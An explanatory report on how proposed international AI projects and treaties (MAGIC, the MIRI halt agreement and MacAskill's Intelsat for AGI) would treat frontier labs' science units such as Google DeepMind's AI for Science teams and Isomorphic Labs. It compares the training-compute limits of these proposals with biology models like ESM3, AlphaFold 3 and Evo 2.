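# What would happen to AI companies' science divisions under an international AI project

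## What is an international AI project, and what would it take from the companies?

An international AI project is a body run by several governments that holds the sole right to build the most advanced AI. No such body exists, but researchers have published several designs since 2023. Under all of them, the companies that now build the most advanced AI would have to stop or continue under the project's direction. Some of these companies also employ scientists who use AI to predict the shapes of proteins, design drugs or forecast the weather. Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has such teams, and its sister company Isomorphic Labs designs drugs. A treaty's effect on this scientific work depends first on what kind of body the governments set up and what it forbids, and the proposals differ considerably on both.

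### Models, weights and training runs

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. A general-purpose model can do many unrelated tasks, such as writing, programming and planning, while a domain-specific model serves one field. The usual example of the latter is AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the three-dimensional structure of proteins. Writers on AI governance often call domain-specific models "narrow AI". A science unit is a team, division or subsidiary of a frontier lab that builds or applies AI for scientific research, and it may well use both kinds of model.

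Engineers build an AI model by setting up a network of adjustable numbers, which an automated process changes until the network does better on its training data. The resulting numbers are the model weights. The largest models have hundreds of billions to trillions of them, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in California. Whoever holds a copy of the weights can run the model or alter it by further training, called post-training. A chemistry team, for example, might train a general-purpose model further on reaction data. Copying weights costs very little compared with producing them, so a project that wanted control of a model would have to secure every copy.

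The size of a training run is the total number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, it performs. A training threshold is an amount of computation above which a run is forbidden, monitored or in need of permission. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) makes the case for regulating AI this way. Chips are physical objects, so an inspector can find them more easily than data or algorithms. Cloud companies already record the size of the jobs they host. A limit on computation also applies to most of the technical designs in use.

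Computation is only a proxy for what a model can do. A threshold covers large training runs whatever their purpose and misses small ones that better methods have made powerful. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that rate holds for four years, the same capability needs one eighty-first of the original computation, and a limit that once kept it out of reach no longer does. Hausenloy and colleagues would respond by lowering the threshold over time. The MIRI draft would also restrict research into better algorithms. Even if a science unit's models are well below the limit when a treaty takes effect, a falling limit could later cover them, and a ban on certain kinds of machine-learning research could cover some of the unit's work.

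### One facility with a monopoly

As Hausenloy and colleagues describe it, the Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) would be a single facility and the only institution in the world allowed to train models above a set amount of computation. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a loosely defined term for AI that matches or exceeds people across most kinds of work. The facility would be in a neutral country such as Singapore, and its hardware would not be connected to the internet. Its scientists would work in separate compartments, pass background checks, accept monitoring of their private lives and sign secrecy agreements backed by the threat of prison. They could not do similar work elsewhere after leaving.

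Outside the facility, a moratorium would cover training runs above the limit. Signatory governments would order cloud companies to block these runs, and would later track AI chips and control their export. The paper also sketches a version with two thresholds, in which national authorities would audit runs above the lower threshold, and runs above the higher one would be illegal by default.

MAGIC would take away a frontier lab's right to train its next large model, but the paper does not propose taking over the company or its products. The consortium would recruit staff, with its exclusive computing power and research as the attraction. Its first experiments would use the largest models of the day (GPT-4, when the paper appeared), which companies own. The paper leaves open whether the consortium would license the weights, buy them or seize them, and any real treaty would have to settle this.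 The paper also sets aside the legislation that a training ban would need and whether governments would agree to one.

The paper concedes that putting everything in one place could slow safety research, and it mentions a looser variant, a network of fewer than ten coordinated laboratories, each with its own scientific direction. An existing company's laboratory could perhaps become part of that network, though the paper does not suggest this.

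MAGIC would begin with narrow systems for particular scientific problems, and would build general-purpose systems later if the earlier ones proved safe enough. The paper predicts that the first results would be breakthroughs like AlphaFold, including medical ones. It also says that narrow AI outside the consortium, in fields like medical imaging, would be unaffected. This implies that MAGIC would want the people in companies' science units but have no legal claim on them.

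### A consortium that hires the companies

The philosopher William MacAskill set out a quite different institution in January 2026 in *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. He calls the design "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites. According to the overview in Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), the United States would run the project from day to day, and other countries would have real influence over a small number of important decisions. The overview argues that this looser arrangement has a better chance of coming about.

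The founding members would be the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with those of countries essential to the chip industry, such as the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project, hold equity, vote in proportion to it and share the profits. Companies could also buy equity, but without votes. The project's data centres would be in several member countries, with switches that the leaders of every founding member could use to shut them down. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted weights, so that no single government could take a finished model. Countries outside the project would receive a share of the equity and access to some of its models if they refrained from frontier training, and would lose all trade in AI if they did not, so a lab could not easily escape the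 rules by moving abroad.

Most importantly for the companies, the project would contract development out to one or more existing firms. Forethought names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as candidates. The project would also pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt, partly to make the contract worth having.

The lab that wins the contract has to remain a legal entity that can sign agreements, employ researchers and receive payment. The company, with its shareholders, employment contracts and other lines of business, could therefore survive the treaty, even though the project would own the models built under the contract. This is an inference, since the proposal does not discuss a contractor's other business, but two of the proposal's provisions support it.

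The first is in the draft treaty appended to the note, which invites companies with a market value above $1 trillion to join as non-founding members. Alphabet, the parent of both Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is worth more than that. It could be an investor in the project, the parent of the project's contractor and the owner of a drug-design business at the same time.

The second is that the ban on outside training has an exception. In the summary of the plan, members ban all frontier training outside the project, but the draft treaty allows a run above the threshold (10^27 FLOP, a thousand times the figure that the MAGIC paper suggested) if the project approves it and can check that the model is not acquiring the ability to automate AI research. Automating AI research means using AI to improve AI, including through machine-learning engineering and chip design, and MacAskill regards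 it as the capability that most needs central control. Another note in Forethought's series argues that a project should restrict only the most dangerous capabilities, this one in particular, and that doing so could help win industry support. MacAskill is unsure whether anyone can separate capabilities in this way.

A lab that lost the competition for the contract would be worse off. It would remain a company and keep its customers and existing models, but it could not train a frontier successor to those models without permission. Its science unit might then be one of the few parts of the business that could still grow.

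The contracting clause is good evidence that a sympathetic author, trying to design something governments might accept, saw no need to dissolve the companies, but it is weak evidence about what governments would sign. MacAskill presents the note as work in progress, has no plans to develop it further and expects many of the specifics to be wrong. He also lists the drawbacks of an international project compared with regulated private development: more centralisation, with a greater danger that someone abuses the power, and less innovation.

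### A halt first, and perhaps a project later

The MIRI draft would impose similar limits on companies, but it sets up no project. In it, Scher and colleagues propose that a coalition led by the United States and China halt progress towards superintelligence, which they define as AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks. No one, including the governments, would continue building it. An Executive Council, at first made up of those two countries, would govern the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate restrictions and verification.

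The agreement would forbid training runs above one threshold, require approval and monitoring for runs between that threshold and a lower one, and leave smaller runs alone. It would reach further into a company's premises than MAGIC does. Any cluster more powerful than sixteen of Nvidia's H100 data-centre chips would have to move into a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would cover far more than the giant data centres of the frontier labs. Inspectors would also look for forbidden research, through measures such as interviewing researchers and protecting whistleblowers. Companies could go on using today's models, and the draft makes exceptions for safe AI with a specific application, such as self-driving cars.

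The paper acknowledges the idea of a joint global project but favors a halt. It argues that nobody yet understands how to make advanced AI act on human values, and that an international body would understand this no better than a company. It raises a project only as a possibility after the halt. Its possible conditions for lifting the restrictions include a research field with years of success in controlling AI, expert agreement that the field's methods work, strong safeguards against misuse, and a "globally-monitored AI development project" that proceeds carefully.

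That could take decades, and it is unclear how the halt would end. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, reviewed major arms-control and environmental treaties, including the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Paris Agreement, and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty altogether. Finke recommends a fixed period, after which an organisation founded at the start would set the conditions for safe development. During a halt, no project would exist to take over a science unit, so its owner would keep it, sell it or close it. A takeover could happen only years later, by which time the unit might be quite different.

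Governments have so far moved towards oversight rather than joint development. In September 2026, leaders and ministers from 21 countries, with the European Commission, called for mandatory testing and suggested a new international body to verify compliance. The United States, China and the United Kingdom were among the countries that did not sign (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In the United States, *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) provides for voluntary government access to certain frontier models for up to 30 days before developers release them to other trusted partners. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, calls this a licensing system in practice. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed agreed limits on how far AI may surpass people in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026.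 Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, points out that the post names neither a first limit nor anyone to check it.

### Absorption, spin-off and exemption

If governments did create a project, one of three things could happen to a science unit. The project could absorb the unit, taking over its staff, models and intellectual property. The unit could be spun off into a separate organisation, outside both the project and its former parent. Or it could be exempted, in which case it would stay with its owner and might go on working under the project's rules.

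None of the three documents makes this choice, because they refer to companies and training runs, not divisions. MAGIC would ban runs above a certain size, whoever carries them out. The MIRI agreement would regulate runs, chips and research topics. Intelsat for AGI would give a contract to a company. If that company were Google DeepMind, the contract might cover only the teams that build general-purpose models, or the whole laboratory, including its protein researchers. The draft treaty doesn't specify which.

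Read literally, all three texts come closest to exemption, since whatever they do not forbid stays legal and with the same owner. But that reading settles only what a unit may train for itself, not whether a drug-design team could still use the parent company's general-purpose models, data centres or engineers. Different parts of a unit could also have different outcomes. For example, the project might hire the machine-learning engineers while the drug programmes stay with the owner.

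## Which science units are at stake, and how are they tied to their parent labs?

Alphabet has the best-documented science units of any company that owns a frontier lab. One is a group inside Google DeepMind, and the other, Isomorphic Labs, is a separate company with outside investors and more than 20 drug programmes. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta also do scientific work, though OpenAI and Anthropic mostly do it by applying their general-purpose models to scientific problems. Whether a government could separate a unit from its lab depends on matters such as who owns the unit, whose computers it uses, and whether its tools would run without the lab's main model.

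### Google DeepMind's science teams

Pushmeet Kohli heads Google DeepMind's AI for Science and Strategic Initiatives Unit. Its fields include biology, materials, fusion, mathematics, software and cybersecurity, according to Google's *Pushmeet Kohli* page. Lubroth's interview with Kohli, *The Three Forms of Scientific Intelligence* (2026), adds weather and quantum computing. Kohli is also chief scientist of Google Cloud, which rents Google's computers and AI models to other organisations. His two roles link the research to Google's commercial business, so a government that tried to separate them would soon have to deal with products that outside institutions already use.

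Several of DeepMind's best-known scientific systems are domain-specific models. AlphaFold predicts a protein's structure from its amino acid sequence. AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs released together in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules, which include most ordinary drugs. More than 3 million researchers in over 190 countries have used the free database of AlphaFold's predictions. AlphaGenome predicts how DNA sequences, and variations in them, affect human cells. Dotson (2026) reported in *Google DeepMind releases new advanced robotics AI model* that DeepMind released AlphaGenome's second version on 11 November 2026. WeatherNext forecasts the weather, and Google credits it with helping to warn Jamaica that Hurricane Melissa would make landfall there, according to *Google I/O and the shift to AI science agents*.

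A model like AlphaFold takes in one kind of data and returns one kind of prediction. It does not depend on Gemini, Google's family of general-purpose models, so if DeepMind gave the weights and code to another organisation, AlphaFold would work just as well there.

The AI co-scientist, by contrast, is a group of agents (programs in which a model plans and carries out steps) that all run on Gemini. They propose hypotheses, debate them and revise the better ones. Google DeepMind (2026) published the research behind the system in *Nature* in May and opened the system to individual researchers through a tool called Hypothesis Generation, which DeepMind, Google Research, Google Cloud and Google Labs built together. Kohli's unit also built AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Gemini and that Google has used to improve its own AI training, according to Google DeepMind's page on its work for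 the US Department of Energy. The same unit therefore studies proteins and helps automate AI research, which is the work MacAskill would most like to see under central control.

Google is moving more of its scientific work onto Gemini. *Gemini for Science* (Kohli and Matias, May 2026) introduced three experimental tools built with the co-scientist, AlphaEvolve and two other systems. It also introduced Science Skills, a package that lets agents draw on more than 30 life-science databases and tools, including AlphaFold's database and AlphaGenome. With these, a researcher can give an agent a task in ordinary language, and the agent decides which specialised tools to use. *Google Antigravity* (Tian, Bileschi and colleagues, October 2026) described how Google's agent platform could find, assess and rank new antimicrobial peptides (short chains of amino acids that kill microbes) within hours.

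In launch material quoted in Pulse 2.0's *Google Reveals Gemini For Science*, Google predicts that general agents, not "narrow, specialized models", will bring a new era of discovery. One commentary on the launch, *Google I/O showed how the path for AI-driven science is shifting* (2026), goes further and argues that autonomous AI scientists make it harder to justify large efforts on tools like AlphaFold and WeatherNext. That seems too strong for now, since DeepMind released AlphaGenome 2 six months after the launch, and an agent that looks up protein structures still needs someone to have predicted them. But if the shift toward general agents continues, separating a science team from its parent lab in 2030 would take much more away from the team than separating it today.

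On 5 August 2026, DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis stepped down as chief executive to become the lab's chairman and Alphabet's chief scientist (Nolan, 2026, *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*). Koray Kavukcuoglu, formerly chief technology officer, took over the daily running of the lab and reports to Sundar Pichai, the head of Google and Alphabet. Kavukcuoglu said the lab would "double down" on the Gemini models, frontier research and products, according to Engadget's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping down* (2026). Hassabis remained chief executive of Isomorphic Labs.

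### Isomorphic Labs

Hassabis founded Isomorphic within Alphabet in 2021 to make a business out of AlphaFold. Alphabet still has a stake in it and, on the available evidence, controls it, so it is not a spin-off in the sense used here, though journalists often call it a DeepMind spinout.

The company's main asset is a set of models called the Isomorphic Labs Drug Design Engine, or IsoDDE. Many drugs work by fitting into a pocket on a protein and changing what the protein does. AlphaFold 3 can predict how a molecule and a protein fit together, but it is less accurate when the pair is unlike anything in its training data, which is the case for many of the most interesting drug targets. Chemists also need to know how tightly the molecule will bind, and they can't determine that from the shape alone.

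In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs published results for some of IsoDDE's capabilities. IsoDDE was more than twice as accurate as AlphaFold 3 on the hardest part of the Runs N' Poses benchmark, the protein-molecule pairs least similar to the training data. On 334 pairs of antibodies and the molecules they recognise, it made highly accurate predictions 2.3 times as often as AlphaFold 3 and 19.8 times as often as Boltz-2, an openly available model. It also estimated binding strength more accurately than the best physics-based methods, in less time and at lower cost, and found new binding pockets from a protein's amino acid sequence alone.

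These are all improvements in prediction, and a well-designed molecule can still fail in patients. But they matter a good deal to whether Isomorphic could separate from DeepMind, because in 2021 its prospects depended on a model that DeepMind had built, and by 2026 it had a better one of its own.

It is less clear whether the company could do without Gemini. In its November funding announcement, Isomorphic Labs (2026) credited part of its progress to "powerful proprietary agents" that reason about biological systems. Such agents are usually built on a general-purpose language model, but the announcement does not name one. If they are built on Gemini, Isomorphic would need to keep its access or find a replacement after a separation.

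#### Partners and clinical trials

Isomorphic earns money by designing molecules for drug companies. It signed its first two deals, with Eli Lilly and Novartis, in January 2024, and BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'Isomorphic Labs Ltd.'* puts their combined value at $3 billion. Lilly paid $45 million at signing and Novartis paid $37.5 million, and the rest depends on the drugs reaching agreed milestones. Johnson & Johnson has since become a partner.

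In one such partnership, announced on 19 November 2026, Merck and Isomorphic are looking for small-molecule drugs against a single cancer target. Merck supplies data for IsoDDE to run on, and Isomorphic returns molecular designs. Merck then handles preclinical and clinical development, manufacturing and sales, according to Morningstar's *Merck, Isomorphic Labs Enter Strategic Research Collaboration* (2026). Isomorphic also designs its own drugs, mainly for cancer and immune diseases. It plans to take these through early trials and then license them, as Fortune (2025) reported.

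According to R&D World, no Isomorphic drug had reached a patient by May 2026, when the company had 17 active programmes. Hassabis had said trials would begin by the end of 2025, but in January 2026 he moved the date to the end of 2026, according to Reuters' *Google-backed Isomorphic Labs delays clinical trial timeline* (2026). He later told Bloomberg that he had misspoken about the first date and had meant preclinical work. In November he declined to give a new target, but said regulatory submissions were on track and the company would have more to announce in 2027. By November the company had more than 20 programmes, according to Dina's *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn in a round led by Sequoia and Greenoaks* (2026).

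If a treaty took effect in the next few years, Isomorphic would probably be in the middle of its first trials. Changing owners then would be awkward, because a trial needs a sponsor who answers to regulators and pays for patients' care over several years.

#### Investors and Alphabet's stake

Isomorphic has raised $7.7 billion in three rounds, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Isomorphic Labs raises $5bn for AI drug design as first trials approach* (2026).

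| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Other named investors |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | $600 million | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV |
| May 2026 | $2.1 billion | Thrive Capital | Alphabet, GV, CapitalG, MGX, Temasek, UK Sovereign AI Fund |
| November 2026 | $5 billion | Greenoaks, Sequoia Capital | Alphabet, Andreessen Horowitz, all the earlier investors |

GV and CapitalG are Alphabet's own investment funds. MGX is from Abu Dhabi and Temasek is from Singapore, and Bloomberg's *Alphabet's Isomorphic Labs Nets $2.1 Billion For AI Drug Design* (2026) describes the May round as new support from sovereign wealth funds. With the British fund, state-backed investors from three countries now have money in Isomorphic. MacAskill's list of founding members for an international project includes the United Kingdom but not the United Arab Emirates or Singapore. Under that design, the British government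 would be negotiating over a company it had invested in, and two of its fellow investors would come from countries without a founder's vote.

Alphabet has not published the size of its stake in Isomorphic. Endole, a website that republishes the UK company register, showed in December 2025 that Isomorphic had one shareholder and that Alphabet was its controller. British companies must name anyone who holds more than a quarter of their shares or votes, so being listed as controller is consistent with a stake of either 30% or 100%. The single shareholder is puzzling because Thrive Capital had invested nine months earlier. Perhaps the investors hold their shares through a parent company that owns the British one.

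Alphabet probably still owns most of Isomorphic, judging by the November round. Isomorphic did not disclose its valuation, but Bloomberg had reported beforehand that it would be about $50 billion. At that price, $5 billion buys roughly a tenth of the company, and Alphabet bought some of that tenth itself. Outsiders could hold a majority only if they had bought very large stakes in the two earlier rounds, at a small fraction of November's price. The business section of Alphabet's annual report for 2025 lists Isomorphic under "Other Bets", a group that also includes the self-driving car company Waymo.

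Isomorphic may not stay tied to Alphabet. Hassabis said in May that a full separation was "definitely one of the options", Quartz reported. Isomorphic's owners might spin it off for ordinary business reasons before any treaty exists.

### OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta

OpenAI's scientific work is hard to separate from frontier AI because it relies mostly on the company's general-purpose models. The weights a chemist would use are also used to write software and answer customers' questions. OpenAI could move its scientists into a new company, but they would lose their main tool unless that company received a copy of the model.

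Anthropic's scientific products depend on its main models in the same way. Claude for Life Sciences, which the company launched in October 2025, connects its general-purpose Claude models to laboratory software and research databases. If Anthropic lost the right to run Claude, very little of the product would remain.

Microsoft and Meta have done more with domain-specific models. Microsoft Research set up its AI for Science group in 2022. The group's models include MatterGen, which proposes new materials, and Aurora, which forecasts weather and air pollution. Meta's researchers have released large chemistry datasets and models trained on them. Meta closed its protein team in 2023, and some of the team's members founded a company, EvolutionaryScale.

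### What a separation would have to cut or replace

Isomorphic has shares, accounts and contracts in its own name, so Alphabet could sell it without first deciding what belongs to it. It also has its own intellectual property. In August 2026 IPqwery's *Isomorphic Labs Limited* listed 21 patent entries and 38 trademarks. The list covers several jurisdictions, so the number of separate inventions is probably smaller. DeepMind's science teams have nothing comparable, so to spin one off, Alphabet would have to create a company and decide which patents, code, data and people to put into it.

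People would be hard to divide in both cases. Hassabis runs Isomorphic, chairs DeepMind and is chief scientist of their common parent. A real separation would presumably require him to leave one side, and investors may care which. Greenoaks mentioned Hassabis and Max Jaderberg, Isomorphic's president, by name when it explained its investment in November. The overlap was wider in 2025, when Colin Murdoch was both president of Isomorphic and DeepMind's chief business officer, according to The Decoder's *Isomorphic Labs prepares for its first human trials*.

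Below the top level, Isomorphic has its own workforce in London, Lausanne and Cambridge, Massachusetts. Rallies' *Isomorphic Labs' $2.1B Series B Boosts AI Drug Pipeline Toward 2026 Trials* gives its headcount as more than 350 in May 2026. It is harder to say who belongs to DeepMind's science unit. Hypothesis Generation came from four parts of Google, and some of the engineers who worked on it may spend most of their time on other products.

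Computing power also ties the science units to their parents, though a unit with enough money could buy some of it elsewhere. Hassabis told Bloomberg in November that Isomorphic has "very secure compute pipelines". Alphabet is presumably the main supplier, since it designs its own AI chips and runs its own data centres. With $5 billion in new capital, an independent Isomorphic could rent capacity elsewhere, at least under today's rules. Under the MIRI draft, any sizeable cluster would have to be in a monitored facility. DeepMind's teams use Google's computers as an internal resource, so they would need a supply contract and the money to pay for it from their first day outside.

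The loss of a base model would be harder to make up for. Without Gemini, AlphaFold would keep working but the co-scientist would stop. Engineers could rebuild the co-scientist on another company's model or on one with public weights, but they would have to test the whole system again. If the treaty also stopped other companies from training better models, the replacement might never improve much.

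Data and licences tie the units to each other and to outsiders. DeepMind and Isomorphic released AlphaFold 3 together, so a separation agreement would have to state which of them may use it commercially and build on it. The public licence would not be enough for a drug company, because it gives academics access to the weights only for non-commercial use. Merck shared data with Isomorphic for one project, so a new owner could not safely assume it may train on that data. DeepMind has also promised US national laboratories access to AlphaEvolve and AlphaGenome, and someone would have to take over that commitment.

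The table compares these ties for Isomorphic and for the two kinds of work inside DeepMind. Some entries on computing and base models are inferences.

| Tie | Isomorphic Labs | AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext | AI co-scientist and related tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | Separate company; Alphabet probably holds a majority | Part of Google | Part of Google |
| Leadership | Hassabis, also DeepMind's chairman | Kohli, also at Google Cloud | Kohli, with other Google divisions |
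| Staff | Own workforce at three sites | Google employees | Google employees from several divisions |
| Computing power | Probably Alphabet; could rent elsewhere | Google's data centres | Google's data centres, including to run Gemini |
| Base model | Own models; the agents' base model is not public | No known need for Gemini | Gemini |
| Data and licences | Shared history with AlphaFold 3; partners' data | Public and Google-held data; promises to outside users | Gemini's terms; access to outside databases |

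### Three kinds of unit

Isomorphic is the clearest example of a separate company with domain-specific models. A government could treat it much like any other drug company with a large shareholder, and the shareholder could sell its stake. But Isomorphic's agents may depend on Gemini. If they do, and if the company comes to rely on them as heavily as its investors seem to hope, it will need Gemini for its daily work despite being formally independent.

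The teams behind AlphaFold, AlphaGenome and WeatherNext, along with Microsoft's AI for Science group, work inside their parent companies and have domain-specific models. Those models could keep working under almost any owner, but the teams are not separate legal entities and have no independent funding. AlphaFold's database is free to use, so a new organisation that took it over would need a funder.

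The co-scientist and Claude for Life Sciences run on the same general-purpose models that their labs use for everything else. The scientific part of such a tool is often a fairly thin layer of instructions, software connections and expert knowledge on top of the model. An international project that took control of the model would also decide whether the tool could keep running, even if the treaty never mentioned science.

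Science units differ internally as well as from each other. Kohli's unit contains both AlphaFold and the co-scientist, so a single decision about "DeepMind's science division" would treat two very different things alike. The tools also increasingly work together. For example, a Gemini agent can look up a structure in AlphaFold's database. A treaty could stop the agent and leave the database alone, and a biologist would then have to do the agent's steps by hand.

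## Which of their models would the proposed rules forbid?

Two of the three proposals, the MIRI draft and MAGIC, would forbid a new training run the size of ESM3's. ESM3, which designs new proteins, was trained in 2024 with slightly more computation than either would allow. A run the size of AlphaFold 3's would be legal under both, though it would probably need approval under the MIRI draft. No known biology model comes close to the limit in the third proposal, MacAskill's draft treaty. These limits apply to training, so a science unit could generally keep using the models it already had.

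### The limits

The MIRI draft, by Scher and colleagues, has the most detailed rules. It would forbid new training runs above 10^24 FLOP and require approval for those above 10^22. Post-training has a lower limit of 10^23 FLOP. Any further training of a model that predates the agreement counts as post-training, so a science unit updating such a model could use only a tenth of the computation it could use to train a new one.

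These numbers are deliberately cautious. The 10^24 limit is a little below the compute developers used to train near-frontier models in mid-2025, such as DeepSeek-V3 at about 3 × 10^24, which leaves some room for better algorithms. By then developers had trained between 50 and 100 models above the limit, many of them with public weights. Scher and colleagues reason that governments cannot stop people from running those models but can stop anyone from altering them on a large scale. Reaching the 10^22 threshold would take sixteen H100 chips about a week, which is more computing than a hobbyist would do by accident.

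To get approval, a developer would have to give the agreement's technical body its training code, an estimate of the computation and supervised access to all the training data. American and Chinese inspectors would both have to be on site and agree in writing, and the run could use only methods from an approved list. If Isomorphic wanted to train on a partner's data, it might have to show that data to representatives of two governments. The inspectors could not take copies away, but a drug company might still refuse to let them see it.

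For MAGIC, Hausenloy and colleagues suggested a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a footnote in 2023. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that tracks how much computation AI models use, estimates that training GPT-4 took about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. The suggested limit was about a twentieth of what OpenAI had already used.

MacAskill's draft treaty for Forethought would require the project's approval and oversight for any run above 10^27 FLOP. The project could change this limit as algorithms improved.

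### What existing models used

For most language models, and for protein models with a similar design, a simple formula gives the approximate training computation:

training computation ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the model's weights, and a token is a unit of data, such as part of a word or one amino acid. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four to work out how to adjust the parameters, or about six in total. *Compute-intensive models*, a table of Epoch AI's estimates, applies this formula to Meta's general-purpose model Llama 3.1-405B. It has 405 billion parameters and was trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, which gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations (FLOP).

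The largest version of EvolutionaryScale's ESM3 has 98.5 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.8 trillion tokens, according to *Simulating 500 million years of evolution with a language model* (Hayes, Rao and colleagues, 2024). The formula gives 1.06 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute, and the paper reports 1.07 × 10^24. The reported figure is 7% above the limit in the MIRI draft and about a thousandth of MacAskill's limit.

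Whether ESM3 exceeds the limit depends on how a treaty counts tokens. Its training data contained only 771 billion different tokens, so the model must have been trained on many of them more than once. A developer who counted each token once would get 4.6 × 10^23 FLOP and appear to be well within the limit. The MIRI draft avoids this problem by counting operations instead.

Hayes and colleagues also trained two smaller versions of ESM3, with 7.7 billion and 1.4 billion parameters. Under the MIRI draft, a new run the size of the larger one would need approval, but anyone could train the smaller one without it.

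The formula does not work for AlphaFold 3, which compares amino acids in pairs and so does much more computation per parameter than a language model. But Epoch AI has found that the largest protein language models use about ten times as much computation as the largest specialised models, the category that includes AlphaFold. If ESM3 is representative of those language models, AlphaFold 3 probably took around 10^23 FLOP or less.

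Evo 2, a DNA model from the Arc Institute in California, has 40 billion parameters. The institute reported training it on 9.3 trillion DNA letters, each of which is a token. The formula gives about 2.2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as ESM3, though the true figure could differ somewhat because Evo 2's design is unusual.

The largest training run for a general-purpose model in Epoch AI's summary of key findings is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025. Newer models may well have used more, but frontier labs rarely publish the figures.

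| Model | Field | Training computation (FLOP) | New run of this size under the MIRI draft | Under MAGIC's 10^24 limit | Share of MacAskill's limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESM3, smallest | Proteins | 2.7 × 10^21 | Free | Allowed | 0.0003% |
| ESM3, middle | Proteins | 2.5 × 10^22 | Needs approval | Allowed | 0.0025% |
| AlphaFold 3 | Molecular structure | Around 10^23 or less (inferred) | Probably needs approval | Allowed | About 0.01% or less |
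| ESM3, largest | Proteins | 1.07 × 10^24 | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.1% |
| Evo 2 | DNA | About 2.2 × 10^24 (calculated) | Forbidden | Forbidden | 0.2% |
| Llama 3.1-405B | General-purpose | 3.8 × 10^25 | Forbidden | Forbidden | 4% |
| Grok 4 | General-purpose | About 5 × 10^26 | Forbidden | Forbidden | 50% |

Other biology models fit the same pattern. In 2026 Epoch AI surveyed 1,196 of them and found training runs from 10^17 to 10^24 FLOP. The largest used about a hundredth of the compute of frontier runs. However, Epoch had compute figures for only a small share of the models, and it has little information about those that drug companies develop in-house.

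IsoDDE, Isomorphic's drug-design engine, is one of those in-house models. If its computation started at AlphaFold 3's level in 2024 and grew about 2.2-fold a year, like that of other specialised models, it would have reached very roughly 4 × 10^23 FLOP by February 2026. All three proposals would allow a run of that size, though the MIRI draft would require approval. IsoDDE's computation may have grown faster than average, since Isomorphic has more money than most developers of such models.

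Enforcing a treaty's limit would require the developers' own records, because outside estimates are too rough. When Epoch infers a language model's training computation from its test scores, the result is off by a factor of 2.2 on average, and ESM3 exceeds the MIRI limit by only 7%.

Biology models will probably stay below MacAskill's limit for several years. Epoch found that the training compute of the largest protein language models has grown about 3.7-fold a year since 2021, compared with about 5-fold for frontier language models. At that rate, starting from ESM3 in mid-2024, protein models would reach 10^27 FLOP in late 2029. Epoch's range for the growth rate is 2-fold to 6-fold a year, so the date could be anywhere between 2028 and 2034.

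### Large models that cannot plan or write code

Under a limit on computation, ESM3 counts as more dangerous than a small chatbot, although it cannot write a sentence. It outputs amino acids, codes for three-dimensional shape, and labels for a protein's features and functions. Its developers trained it by hiding parts of these descriptions and having it predict what was missing. They then used it to design a fluorescent protein that shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein. This is impressive biology, but it has little to do with planning, programming or AI research.

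Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit what models can do, but they chose to limit computation because nobody can reliably predict a model's abilities before training it. This is a strong reason to limit computation for general-purpose models, which have often surprised their developers, but a much weaker one for a model whose outputs can only describe proteins. Someone could still misuse such a model to make a dangerous protein. That might justify separate controls, but it is a different danger from superintelligence, and Scher and colleagues did not choose the 10^24 FLOP threshold with it in mind.

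MAGIC has a similar problem, because Hausenloy and colleagues want narrow AI to flourish outside the consortium but make no exception for it in their suggested limit. This made little difference in 2023. Of the biology models from that period that Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives* discusses, the Chinese protein model xTrimoPGLM-100B had used the most computation, at about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, which was under the limit. ESM3 exceeded the limit the following year.

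The conflict would get worse if governments lowered the limit to offset better algorithms. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would have to fall to about 1.2 × 10^22 after four years. By then, even training a new model with as much compute as AlphaFold 3 could be illegal, because of progress in language models that might not have helped protein models. The MIRI draft's restrictions on AI research should slow such progress and might make these cuts unnecessary.

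Researchers disagree about how much biology would lose. Epoch concluded in a 2026 survey that a lack of data holds biological AI back more than a lack of computation does. The ESM team's later work supports this to some extent. Biohub's *ESM Cambrian* describes a newer family of protein models that have at most 6 billion parameters and predict which parts of a protein touch each other more accurately than earlier ESM models did. But Hayes and colleagues found that scale helped ESM3 considerably. The largest version was the best at the hardest design tasks, and it improved much more than the smaller versions after further training on examples of good and bad designs.

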